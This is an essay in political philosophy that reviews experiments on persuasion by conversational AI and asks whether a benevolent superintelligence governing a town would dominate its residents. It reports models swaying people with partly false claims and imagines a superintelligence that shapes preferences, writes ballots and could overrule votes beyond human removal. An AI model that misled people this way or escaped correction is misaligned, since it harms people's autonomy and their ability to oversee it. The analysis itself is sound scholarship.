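In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most effective methods could move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points if they had disagreed to begin with.

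The models persuaded people mainly with factual claims, some of them false. Telling a model to give plenty of information made it 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than the simple instruction. Asking for more information also made the models less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

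Personalising the arguments helped very little, adding less than half a point on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. So the systems in these experiments did not persuade people through a deep understanding of individuals. Whether a superintelligence could do much more with that understanding is an open question.

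Elections are a harder test, since many people already have a favourite candidate. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In a short conversation, an AI argued for one of the two leading candidates. It changed people's preferences between the candidates more than video advertisements typically do, and also changed their voting intentions. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effect would be as large in a real campaign.

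Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested several AI models against ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. After coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters were still less persuasive. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

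This experiment also measured a real choice. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

### Did it last, and did people notice?

Most of the effect faded. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36 and 42 percent of it remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. The 2026 experiment had the longest follow-up. After five to ten months, an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had become too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision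 to donate.

A shift of 1.9 points is small, but it came from conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. If the effects of repeated conversations add up, a system that people consult every day could move them much further. But people might also tire of it or hear the other side from someone else. These experiments can't show which would happen, because none of them follows people through years of daily use.

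People who know that an AI is trying to persuade them may still not notice when it misleads them. In the 2026 experiment, whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost nothing to do with how many of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that in earlier research, labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive. Suspicion of bias seems to protect people better. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they had reason to think it was politically biased. The superintelligence in the riverside town has never backed a side or overruled a vote, so the residents have little reason to be suspicious.

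It is less clear that any of these experiments changed what people want. Someone may turn against the flood meadow because she now believes it would breed mosquitoes, and still want somewhere quiet with birds. Most of the measured shifts in opinion probably came from changed beliefs like hers, since information worked better than appeals to values. Such shifts could still decide a vote, but raising a generation to love parks would change what people want.

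### From conversations to conditions

Two experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite come closer to changing people's conditions. In one, Facebook altered which posts 689,003 users saw, and the emotions those users expressed shifted without anyone arguing with them. In the other, researchers had people give up Facebook before the 2018 American elections. Those who did followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. So part of what they had thought and felt depended on a service they used every day.

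Even these experiments changed only one service, for people who had grown up without it or were already old enough to use it. No experiment has tested what happens when an AI sets the prices, runs the schools and supplies the news for a person's whole life. There is evidence that present systems can change opinions and some choices, usually for a short time, but it neither confirms nor rules out the deeper and more lasting influence that a superintelligence might have.

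### If persuasion becomes cheap

*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models mathematically what rulers would do with such tools, and does not report findings about any actual government. In each period of the model, an elite wants one of two policies and needs the support of half the public to enact it. Its preference depends on circumstances, which may change in the next period. The elite can pay to shift public support, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

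Suppose that getting its way is worth 100 to the elite, and that moving support by *x* percentage points costs *x*². If 42 percent support the elite's policy, it needs another 8 points to reach 50 percent. Those points cost 64, so the elite pays for them. If only 38 percent support the policy, the 12 points it needs would cost 144, so the elite leaves opinion alone. But if AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, those 12 points cost only 36, and the elite would pay to overturn a majority that was too expensive to overturn before.

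When the public is evenly split, the elite needs only a small push to get a majority for either policy, which is useful if circumstances change later. Kunievsky proves that a single elite will therefore either leave opinion where it is or move it towards an even split. Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. If two opposed elites take turns in power, however, an evenly split public is also easy for the rival to win over, so each may prefer to push opinion so far to its own side that the other can't afford to bring it back.

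The model assumes that support stays where the elite moves it until someone pays to move it again. The chatbot experiments suggest otherwise, at least for single conversations, so a real elite would probably have to keep paying. The model also assumes that members of the public can't organise or learn to distrust whoever is persuading them.

Kunievsky's elite wants to get its policies and doesn't mind if half the public is disappointed. If its aims could change, it would gain by keeping the public divided. A superintelligence that cared only about satisfaction would gain by bringing people into agreement, because in an evenly split town every vote leaves about half the residents with something they didn't want. A researcher who watched only for growing division could therefore miss the superintelligence's influence.

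## Is it still power if everything is done in people's interests?

Suppose the parks really are good for the riverside town. People who grow up with them walk more, live longer and know their neighbours, and a boatyard or a flood meadow would have left them worse off. The superintelligence foresaw this and set the school programme accordingly. It has shaped what a generation wants, but by Lukes's 1974 definition it has no power over them.

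### Power as harm

In 1974 Lukes wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B "in a manner contrary to ...". He used harm to interests to distinguish power from the countless other effects people have on one another. In his map of the ways one party can significantly affect another, he classed coercion, force and manipulation, which involve conflicting interests, as forms of power, and inducement, encouragement and persuasion, which don't, as influence. Authority appears in both categories, but it is a form of power only if interests conflict.

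Conflict can be latent, meaning that it would come into the open if people became aware of their interests. But these residents would still want the parks if they fully understood their interests, so the superintelligence belongs on the side of the map without conflict. Its lessons count as encouragement, and its ballots count as authority that everyone accepts.

Suppose a second town has identical lessons, ballots and votes, but the soil under its parks contains lead that slowly makes the children ill. There the superintelligence does have power over the residents, because it has led them to want something that harms them. A researcher could read every lesson plan and interview every voter in both towns without finding the difference, because the towns differ only in their soil.

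The definition is also hard to apply when a decision helps some people and harms others. If the park takes away the boat owners' moorings, the same ballot gives the superintelligence power over them and only influence over the families. A boat owner with small children is in both groups. Lukes later admitted that he had wrongly treated each person's interests as a single thing, ignoring that they can conflict.

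In the same 1974 text, Lukes criticised the sociologist Talcott Parsons for tying power to the pursuit of collective goals, which meant that coercion, exploitation and manipulation were not power by definition. Lukes's own definition excluded benevolent control in much the same way.

### Two answers about benevolent power

Lukes saw that benevolence was a hard case, and he briefly discussed a situation in which A and B want different things but what A wants is in B's real interests. The woman who wants the flood meadow would be in B's position if the meadow were going to flood her own house within ten years, she refused to believe this, and the superintelligence left the meadow off the ballot for her sake.

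One possible answer is that A has power over B only until B recognises her real interests. Lukes called such power "self-annihilating". Once the woman sees that the meadow would have flooded her house, she stops wanting the meadow, which ends the conflict and therefore the power.

Alternatively, one can say that autonomy is one of a person's real interests, and that controlling her when she objects violates it. On this view, the superintelligence can't control her purely for her own good, because the control harms her, so it has exercised power over her even if it saved her house.

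Lukes found the appeal to autonomy attractive, but he thought it turned nearly all influence into power. On that account, a friend who hides a drunk woman's car keys exercises power over her just as a tyrant would. He therefore leaned towards the view that the power ends once people recognise that what was done was in their real interests. But he saw that this view could become a "paternalist licence for tyranny", because any ruler can say that his subjects will thank him later.

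Lukes's safeguard was that B, not A, must identify B's real interests. B must do so under conditions of relative autonomy and, in particular, independently of A's power, for example through democratic participation.

This rules out the easiest abuse. Suppose the woman changes her mind after five years of flood reports, all from the superintelligence's news service. Her change of mind wouldn't show that its power over her had ended, because that power may have caused the change. Her new opinion would count for more if she had hired a surveyor from another town.

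Lukes also quotes a test from the political theorist William Connolly that he considers close to his own. One policy is more in a person's interest than another if she would choose its results after experiencing both. The test would work well for choosing between two brands of coffee, but less well for choosing between a meadow and a park, because living with either for years may change the person choosing. In the town, the superintelligence also decides which one she lives with first.

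Both of Lukes's answers assume a disagreement. He applied the appeal to autonomy to cases where B objects or resists, and the idea that power ends once B recognizes his real interests to cases where A and B currently want different things. The generation that grew up with the parks doesn't object and doesn't want anything else. As Lukes worded them, neither answer gives a reason to say that the superintelligence has power over these people. This is odd, because his book argues that the greatest power prevents disagreement from arising.

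### From harm to compliance

By 2005 Lukes had given up his 1974 definition. He now thought it better to define power as agents' abilities to bring about significant effects, whether by furthering their own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse. In 1974 he had described only domination, which is one kind of power.

Lukes took several examples of beneficial power from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg. Seat belt laws limit drivers' freedom in order to protect them. Parents, teachers and therapists often use power over people to make them more capable. He added orchestra conductors and sports coaches, whose players have to obey them for the group to achieve anything.

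In the preface (published by Circus Bazaar) to the new March 2026 edition of his book, Lukes describes social and political power as the capacity to secure other people's compliance, whether they gain by it, lose by it or neither. By this definition, a benevolent superintelligence that can secure people's compliance has power over them, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

| Lukes's definition | The parks are good for the residents | The parks make the residents ill |
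|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Influence or accepted authority, but not power | Power |
| 2005 and 2026 | Power, which may be beneficial | Power, and also domination |

A superintelligence that gave people only what they already wanted would be a harder case. It would resemble Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to keep to the right when they would have done so anyway. But the superintelligence could still get people to do something else if it tried, and Lukes now counts that capacity as power.

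Lukes still uses interests to judge how much power someone has. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who can't, because a death sentence affects people's interests more deeply. By this standard, the good the superintelligence does is a sign of how powerful it is, whereas under the 1974 definition it meant the superintelligence had no power at all. Lukes offers no rule for weighing a slight effect on many people against a deep effect on a few, but an agent that determines a whole town's housing, health and schooling would be very powerful by almost any rule.

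A drawback of the wider definition is that saying someone has power over others no longer implies wrongdoing. A resident who learns that the superintelligence has power over her may see nothing to object to, since her dentist has power over her too. Lukes's word for the objectionable kind of power is "domination". He defines it, with a phrase from the philosopher Spinoza, as the ability to constrain people's choices by impeding them from living "as their own nature and judgment dictate".

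Spinoza's list of ways to have a man in one's power includes doing him such a great favour that he puts his benefactor's wishes and judgment ahead of his own. Lukes notes that Spinoza treated all such power as domination. Lukes disagrees and mentions the sociologist Richard Sennett's argument that depending on others can be dignified.

Wartenberg's examples raise the question of whether the help leaves people more able to manage alone. A good driving instructor teaches her pupil to drive without her. If a superintelligence wrote a better ballot every year, residents might lose the ability to write one themselves, and their dependence would then look less like a pupil's and more like that of Spinoza's grateful man.

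Under Lukes's revised definition, then, a benevolent superintelligence can have power. Whether it dominates anyone is still an open question, because Lukes says that domination works against the interests of those under it, and somebody has to decide what those interests are.

### Who decides what people's interests are?

Saying that something is in a person's interests already gives a reason for it, so Lukes expected people with different politics to understand interests differently. In his account, liberals take people's interests to be what they want, as shown by their political participation. Reformists also count wants that people hide or express only indirectly. Radicals think that a system may produce wants that work against the people who have them, and that those people's interests are then what they would want if they were able to choose. Lukes thought that the first dimension of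 power presupposes the liberal view, the second the reformist view and the third the radical view.

In the riverside town, a liberal would say that the four out of five young voters who chose the park showed what their interests were by choosing it. A reformist would also look for people like the woman who wants the meadow. A radical would ask what those young voters would have chosen if they had been brought up differently. If the liberal is right, a superintelligence that successfully shapes people's wants can hardly act against their interests, because their interests are judged by the wants it shaped.

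Most of Lukes's critics attacked the radical view. Polsby had already made the basic objection in 1963, in arguing against theories of class. He wrote that an analyst who can assign a class its "real" interests can dismiss any disagreement from that class as false consciousness, a mistaken view of its own position. No evidence could then prove the analyst wrong. In the town, a researcher might claim that the residents' real interest was in a meadow. If they denied it, she would blame their schooling and treat firmer denials as stronger evidence that the schooling had worked.

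Lukes answered that claims about real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute, such as hypotheses about how people choose when power over them weakens. This is a fair reply to Polsby if researchers say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

Bradshaw, the first critic to respond to Lukes's book in print, thought that this kind of reasoning led towards "a ridiculously barren, asocial arena", because finding out what people really want would mean removing the influence of schools, then parents, then neighbours, until no social influences remained. But Lukes required only relative autonomy and, in particular, independence from the power in question. Without the superintelligence's lessons, the residents would still have had parents, friends and other teachers.

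Benton made the stronger objection that when a researcher works out what B would choose under better conditions, B has not chosen anything. Even a well-meaning researcher is still assigning interests to B. The researcher also chooses which imaginary conditions count, and Benton asked why they should be conditions of relative autonomy.

Lukes conceded to Benton that anyone who talks about the third dimension of power has to take a standpoint outside that of the people subject to it. He also said that there is no single correct list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and she has to defend her choice.

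In one of Lukes's examples, the steelworkers of Gary may have had to choose between clean air and their jobs. Following the political scientist Keith Dowding, Lukes suggests that their best interest was to have both. This would have required pollution controls across the United States, so that no town lost work to another. Here the researcher judges people's interests by an option that nobody gave them. She could do the same in the riverside town, where a person who picks the best plan on the ballot may still lose out because of how the superintelligence wrote the ballot.

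But this flexibility weakens the theory. Two researchers with different purposes could disagree about whether the school programme dominates anybody, and Lukes provides no general way to decide who is right. He is probably right that no list of interests would resolve every moral conflict, but this leaves the residents without a clear answer.

Hay found Lukes's account condescending. In his view, it treated ordinary people as dupes whose genuine interests were visible to an enlightened academic in an ivory tower. Lukes replied that "false consciousness" need not mean that the critic has special access to the truth. He uses the term for the power to mislead, which includes censorship, disinformation and making an arrangement look natural when it could be otherwise. He also cites the philosopher Susan Bordo, who observed that women who diet or have cosmetic surgery often know exactly what pressures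 they are under. Their happiness and income may depend on complying.

This reply works well against a superintelligence that lies, or that lets children think every town has always had parks. It works less well against one that truthfully describes all the alternatives but still uses its control over upbringing to make people prefer parks. People in that town need not be deceived, yet the superintelligence could have made them prefer something else.

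Lukes also considers a standard that doesn't depend on people's wants. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have tried to identify the capabilities that any fully human life requires, whatever else a person wants. People could agree on a list of these capabilities before a superintelligence existed. The parks with lead in the soil would clearly fail that standard.

Nussbaum's list might also give grounds to condemn the healthy parks. She thinks a human being shapes their own life in cooperation with others, unlike a herd animal that is pushed around by the world. A town full of healthy, contented people who had never shaped anything would not meet this standard. But Lukes expects some people to reject such a list, and it is too general to settle whether these particular residents should have had a park or a meadow.

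### When nobody is outside

Lukes's safeguard requires B to get far enough away from A's power to form her own view. In ordinary cases this is hard but possible. US Steel dominated Gary but not East Chicago, and the women in Andhra Pradesh who came to reject traditions of deference had development groups to join. The riverside town also has neighbours. But if the superintelligence had set the conditions everywhere for three generations, everyone who might judge its work would have gone to its schools.

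Democratic participation, Lukes's example of how people can identify their interests independently of the power held over them, no longer helps much. The residents can vote, but the superintelligence wrote the ballots and supplied the news they read beforehand. Lukes warned that having options doesn't show that people endorse their lives if those options are loaded.

So it is very hard to tell when benevolent power has ended because people have recognized their real interests. The residents might say that they now understand those interests and are grateful to the superintelligence, but they would say this whether it had served them well or only made them easy to please.

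The appeal to autonomy holds up better because it locates the harm in the control itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the parks. Lukes had resisted this view because it turned almost all influence into power, but that objection matters less now that he counts beneficial control as power. The view would still be too broad as a test of domination, because primary-school teachers constantly make children do things they object to, and most people would not call that domination.

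Many readers of the French philosopher Michel Foucault thought he had shown that power is everywhere and that nobody can choose or reason independently of it. Lukes rejected this more extreme picture. He thought Foucault's rhetoric blurred the difference between domination and other influences, and he insisted that people can be more or less free from the power of others. He seems right about human societies, where many people set the conditions and often disagree. A superintelligence that set all the conditions could bring the extreme picture much closer to the truth.

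Some facts would still be outside the superintelligence's control. A child with lead in her blood is ill regardless of what her school taught her. In 2005 Lukes counted health, nourishment and shelter among the interests that people have regardless of their preferences. Residents who could do their own blood tests would therefore have some protection against a superintelligence that harmed them, but the tests couldn't show what they might have wanted if they had grown up without the superintelligence.

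### Consulting lives that nobody has lived

The forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggests answering that question by consulting hypothetical people outside the superintelligence's influence, if no living person is outside it. The post doesn't discuss Lukes, but it looks for something like his relative autonomy. It tries to define which decisions are truly a person's own, even when she lives in a world run by a superintelligence.

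The argument begins with a comparison to physics. The physical world carries out everything a person does, and she still makes her own decisions. A companion post, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, makes the same comparison and concludes that her decisions would still come from her if a superintelligent will, as well as physical law, lay behind everything around her. But physics, unlike a superintelligence, has no aims. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* accepts that different events can lead the same person to very different lives, and that a superintelligence might change her at a fundamental level.

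To deal with this, the post considers every possible life story of the same woman, under every possible influence. In one she grows up on a farm, in another her parents die young, and in another she meets a brilliant swindler. Her decisions in each story depend on what happens in it, but the whole collection stays the same whatever happens to her in reality, so the superintelligence can't alter it by giving her a particular upbringing.

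In some of these stories, something has replaced her judgment, so they don't show what she would decide. If a machine rewrites her brain, for example, the later decisions are not hers. The post excludes these stories and keeps those with no superintelligence or supremely competent swindler, and perhaps others in which her thinking improves in mild and harmless ways. Her decisions in the remaining stories, taken together, are the standard for what she would legitimately decide.

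This meets some of the objections to Lukes. Bradshaw's objection about a barren, asocial arena no longer applies, because every story includes parents, neighbours and accidents. The approach also partly answers Benton's question about which imaginary conditions should count, since every acceptable life counts and nobody has to pick one upbringing as the true one.

It is difficult to decide which lives are acceptable. Suppose 100 stories represent the whole collection, and the woman prefers the meadow to the park in 55 of them. In 20 of the stories, a persuasive uncle takes her bird-watching every weekend, and in 18 of those she prefers the meadow. If he counts as just an enthusiastic relative, the meadow wins by 55 to 45. If he counts as a manipulator, those 20 stories are excluded and the park wins by 43 to 37. Whoever classifies the uncle decides the result, much as an agenda setter can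 by choosing the order of votes.

There are also far more than 100 possible lives. Somebody has to decide how much weight to give each kind, including how common such uncles should be.

The post proposes to leave most of these questions to the people in the stories, in the hope of reaching what it calls a "fixpoint". Let L be a set of stories that count as legitimate, and let F(L) be the set that the people in L would together accept as legitimate. A fixpoint is then any set for which

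F(L) = L

In other words, the people in the accepted stories would accept exactly those stories.

But there may be several such sets. Suppose people with a religious upbringing accept only religious upbringings as legitimate, and people with a secular upbringing accept only secular ones. Both sets are fixpoints, and they may lead to very different decisions. The stories in which a machine rewrites the woman's brain could form a third, if the rewritten woman approves of that treatment. The post sensibly excludes such stories at the start, but this means somebody outside the stories has to make the first exclusion.

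The stories also have to apply to choices that nobody in them faces. In a world without a superintelligence, the woman votes on plans that people drew up. To learn what she would think of a plan that only a superintelligence could devise, someone has to describe it to her. Today's chatbots can already change people's opinions by supplying facts, so the description might determine her answer. The post warns that with too much help from a superintelligence, the decision would no longer be hers, but without help she might not understand the plan.

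Only a superintelligence could work out complete human lives in this much detail. The post accepts this, and allows that the hypothetical worlds may exist only in the superintelligence's imagination. The superintelligence would not influence the woman's life within each story, but it would still compute the stories, sort them and tell the residents what she had decided. Lukes wanted B to identify her own interests independently of A's power, but here an imaginary B would identify them and A would report what she said.

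A commenter on the post raised a different worry, that people would defer to the superintelligence and never develop the skills to decide for themselves. The post's author replied that the argument was instead about whether human decisions would become unnecessary. Both could be right, since the woman's hypothetical selves might make every important decision while the actual woman lost the ability to make any. The author even allows that humanity might exist only in superintelligent imagination, but suspects this may be too much for most readers.

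The proposal works better as a standard for a superintelligence than as a check on one. A superintelligence that wanted to respect people's judgment could use the stories to notice that it had led the town to an outcome the residents would seldom have reached by themselves. But the residents could not use the stories to find out whether their superintelligence wanted to respect their judgment.

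## Are people dominated by a superintelligence that could overrule them but does not?

The superintelligence has built every plan that won a vote in the riverside town. It may have done so because it had no alternative, because its character or somebody's safeguards make it follow the vote, or because it has never yet wanted anything else. The town's records would look the same in each case, but the residents would be more secure in some cases than in others.

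### Three ways of never overruling

A superintelligence is *unable* if it has no means of overruling a vote. It drafts the plans, but the town's builders carry out the winning one with the town's money, and it can't stop them. A *committed* superintelligence runs the diggers itself, so it could build a boatyard after the town had voted for a park, but it reliably won't. An *uncommitted* one could also build the boatyard, and nothing binds it to follow the vote; it just hasn't wanted to overrule one so far.

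Counting victories, as Dahl did in New Haven, can't distinguish these three, because none has ever defeated anybody. To tell them apart, a researcher has to treat power as a capacity. The political theorist Peter Morriss argued for this in the 1980s. Lukes agreed in 2005 that his own earlier definition had confused having power with using it, a mistake philosophers call the "exercise fallacy".

Dahl's 1957 formula avoids the mistake because it has no term for how likely an agent is to act. If the committed superintelligence refused to build the park, the chance that the town would go without one would be 1. If it builds the park as usual, the chance is 0. Its power over the result is the difference between these chances, which is 1. The uncommitted superintelligence has the same power. The unable superintelligence can't refuse, so it has no power of this kind.

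In the preface that Circus Bazaar published, Lukes describes domination as a potential that is at work even when dormant. But he adds that it may secure compliance only if the powerful use coercion or force from time to time. Residents who have never seen a vote overruled may not think about the possibility, and would then vote as they please. They would still depend on the superintelligence choosing not to overrule them.

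### The kindly master

Whether such dependence is bad in itself is a central question in the republican tradition in political theory, which goes back to ancient Rome. Roman writers held that a slave with a kind master was still unfree, because he could do as he liked only while his master allowed it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit builds a modern theory on this idea, defining freedom as not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one.

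Pettit explains the theory by adding a doorkeeper to an image from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought of a free choice as one in which every door is open. The doorkeeper leaves all the doors open but could close any of them. A person who walks through has the doorkeeper's permission, whether she knows it or not. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, takes up another of Pettit's examples, in which a rider lets a bridled horse go wherever it pleases. The horse isn't free, because where it goes still depends on the rider's whim.

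Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, give a more exact definition, on which a person is free to do something or not to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in the choice. Republicans differ about who must control this ability, but they agree that the control must protect the person whatever the powerful agent wants. The agent dominates her if her only protection is that it is unlikely to want to interfere.

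Unlike Lukes, a republican can identify domination without knowing whether parks are good for the residents. The republican needs to know only whether the residents' choices depend on a will that nobody else controls, which avoids much of the dispute about real interests.

What people have come to want also matters less. Pettit follows Berlin in arguing that a prisoner doesn't become free by learning to enjoy prison. Removing an option reduces a person's freedom even if she would never have chosen it. So if the woman who wanted the flood meadow has stopped wanting it after twenty years of ballots that left it out, she is no freer than before.

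Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, adds that people may be dominated without knowing it, although the dominating agent must know that it has the power. Not every such power is seriously objectionable, and Pettit is mainly concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, associating, moving house and changing jobs. As a rough guide, he uses the "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be afraid or deferential because of someone's power to interfere.

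The uncommitted superintelligence fails this test. Whether the committed one also fails depends on where its commitment comes from. If it respects votes only because of its own good character, it is still a master, though a kind and dependable one. If other people could reliably stop it from building the boatyard, it is much closer to the unable superintelligence.

### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He begins with a remark from 1970 by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if people are lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow's argument goes roughly as follows:

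1. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will.
2. A friendly superintelligence would have this power, even if it never wanted to use it.
3. People could not remove or restrain it, because it could use its greater intelligence to defeat any attempt.
4. So people would be unfree under a friendly superintelligence, even if it never interfered with them.

He concludes that trying to make AI friendly is a distraction, and that anyone who takes the prospect of superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

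Much of Sparrow's argument depends on the third premise, because governments can also interfere in people's lives. He thinks government power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". The government must justify its actions to citizens, who must be able to check it, and ultimately overthrow it, if they aren't convinced. A superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and listened carefully would meet only half of this requirement. Sparrow takes the premise from other writers on superintelligence and doesn't argue for it at length. The premise is false of the unable superintelligence, at least for overruling votes, so his argument applies to the other two.

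Sparrow also considers a machine whose design guarantees that it will never want to harm anyone. He first says that people would still be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. He then says that freedom would require a machine that could not act against people's interests, presumably because it could never want to. These statements are hard to reconcile. He also doubts that such a machine would be a real agent or that anyone could build it, and he worries that it might be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests. Luck replies to the doubt about agency that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents.

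A better question about such a design is who could undo it. If the superintelligence could rewrite its own motives, it could choose to stop restraining itself, as a kindly master could, whereas if only the residents could rewrite them, the design would be more like a constraint under the residents' control.

### Luck's reply

Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but questions whether this would be so bad. Luck compares it to God, whom the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes as all-powerful, all-knowing, perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. God could interfere in anyone's life at will, and nobody could remove God or look God in the eye as an equal. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope that no God exists, however good. Luck suggests that people who would like God to exist could instead reject the idea that they should want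 to be completely free.

Luck's other argument is secular. It compares two futures in which humanity uses a friendly superintelligence to become rich and decadent, grows afraid of losing its luxuries, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten them. In the first, the superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better and concludes that people should want to be "optimally" free, meaning as free as possible while something could still stop them for the right reasons.

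The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should keep some power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's choices, because removing it altogether would deprive children of intimacy and good care. Luck uses this example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, and accepts that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are.

This reply disputes how much Sparrow's conclusion about freedom matters, without challenging the conclusion itself. The comparison with God is also imperfect, because people would decide whether to build a superintelligence but have no such choice about God's existence. Someone could be content to live under a good God and still think it reckless to create a master.

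The two futures are harder to dismiss, but the superintelligence Luck prefers does overrule people when enough is at stake. If the committed superintelligence would never do so, the residents lose the freedom Sparrow cares about without getting the protection Luck wants in exchange. Luck's argument therefore supports only a superintelligence that would make exceptions, and that has never overruled the town because nobody there has ever voted for an atrocity. Residents would have to trust its judgment about what counts as an atrocity, and Luck isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent for this.

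Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, agrees with Sparrow that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who couldn't effectively contest its actions. Rost attributes this domination to the gap in ability. A legislature can leave interest rates to a central bank because it can monitor the bank, judge its performance and take the job back. To contest a decision, people must be able to tell when it is arbitrary, and a superintelligence might understand them far better than they understand it.

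Rost checked a superintelligence with limited authority against six requirements for acceptable government and found structural failures in four. Better institutions might repair two of these, but Rost thinks domination under a permanent gap in ability requires new theory. Giving the residents a switch that cancels the superintelligence's decisions would not be enough, because they would also have to know when to use it. Rost holds that using such an override must not require abilities they lack.

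### What if it almost certainly never will?

Some philosophers think republicans worry too much about power that nobody is likely to use. Goldwater explains that, for Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whether slaves are unfree depends on how likely their masters are to interfere, whereas Pettit thinks slaves are unfree by definition.

If the committed superintelligence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of overruling any given vote, the chance that it overrules at least one of 1,000 votes is about 1 percent. If freedom depends on how likely people are to be overruled, its residents are almost as free as those who live with the unable one. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses a related objection from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argued that the republican view leads to absurd conclusions because it holds that constraints people barely feel make them unfree.

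Pettit answers that people have two separate reasons for concern. One is that someone might interfere with them, which is more worrying the more likely it is. The other is that they are already in someone's power, which remains true even if the probability of interference is tiny. He is replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argued in a 2023 book that domination is inescapable on the republican view, because any group of people might band together against you and so would dominate you already. Pettit says this confuses two kinds of possibility. An employer who can fire you at will dominates you because it is possible *for* the employer to interfere now. Your neighbours do not dominate you just because it is possible *that* they will one day form a group able to interfere with you.

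This distinction makes it harder for a superintelligence to count as unable to overrule people. Suppose it has no diggers but could persuade the town's builders to build the boatyard whenever it liked. Then it already seems to have the power to overrule the vote. It is unable only if it can neither overrule the town itself nor get others to do so.

Anyone who relies on probabilities has to estimate them, and the town's record is a poor guide because the superintelligence writes the ballots. Even the uncommitted superintelligence could have a perfect record by leaving out every plan it would refuse to build. A record of 1,000 votes without an overruling would be good evidence that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000 if the votes were independent and equally likely to provoke one, but we can't assume that when the superintelligence chooses the plans.

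### Does writing the menu count as interference?

Much of the republican literature deals with masters, husbands and employers, who can block or punish a choice, but Pettit defines interference more widely. An agent interferes in a choice if it removes an option, replaces one with something different, misrepresents one, or credibly threatens to do any of these. He says removing an option may involve force or "something like agenda-setting", and counts manipulation as a form of misrepresentation.

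In Pettit's account, a penalty replaces an option with a worse one, while a reward that people can refuse only adds an option. The table applies these ideas to one resident of the town.

| What the superintelligence does | Effect on her options | Interference in Pettit's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the flood meadow from the ballot | Removes one | Yes |
| Cuts the bus budget that follows a no vote | Replaces voting no with something worse | Yes |
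| Falsely reports that meadows spread disease | Misrepresents one | Yes |
| Offers voters a free bus pass, which they can refuse | Adds one | No |
| Holds the park back until the last vote | Leaves her free to vote either way each time | Unclear |
| Raises her to love parks, then offers every plan | Leaves them all open | Apparently not |

The order of votes is a difficult case because Pettit defines an option as something that is up to the person choosing. A resident can vote for the park but cannot choose it on her own, and the superintelligence can determine what the town gets without changing how anyone may vote.

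A test that Pettit proposes for governments works better here. People who dislike a public decision should have good reason to think that it was tough luck, and not necessarily a sign of an ill or indifferent will. In the three-way contest between the park, housing and the boatyard, any plan could win if it was considered last. If the park won, the renters, who like it least, could put that down to luck if the town had drawn the order from a hat, but not if the superintelligence had chosen the order to suit itself.

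Leaving the meadow off the ballot also raises a problem, because an agent can remove only an option that already existed. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks that interference, apart from attacks on a person's body or property, means leaving her with worse choices than she is entitled to. Applying this definition requires deciding what the residents are entitled to find on a ballot. If any resident could propose a plan before the superintelligence took over the drafting, it has taken that option away from them. The definition is less helpful if they never had this right, or if only the superintelligence has thought of the missing plan.

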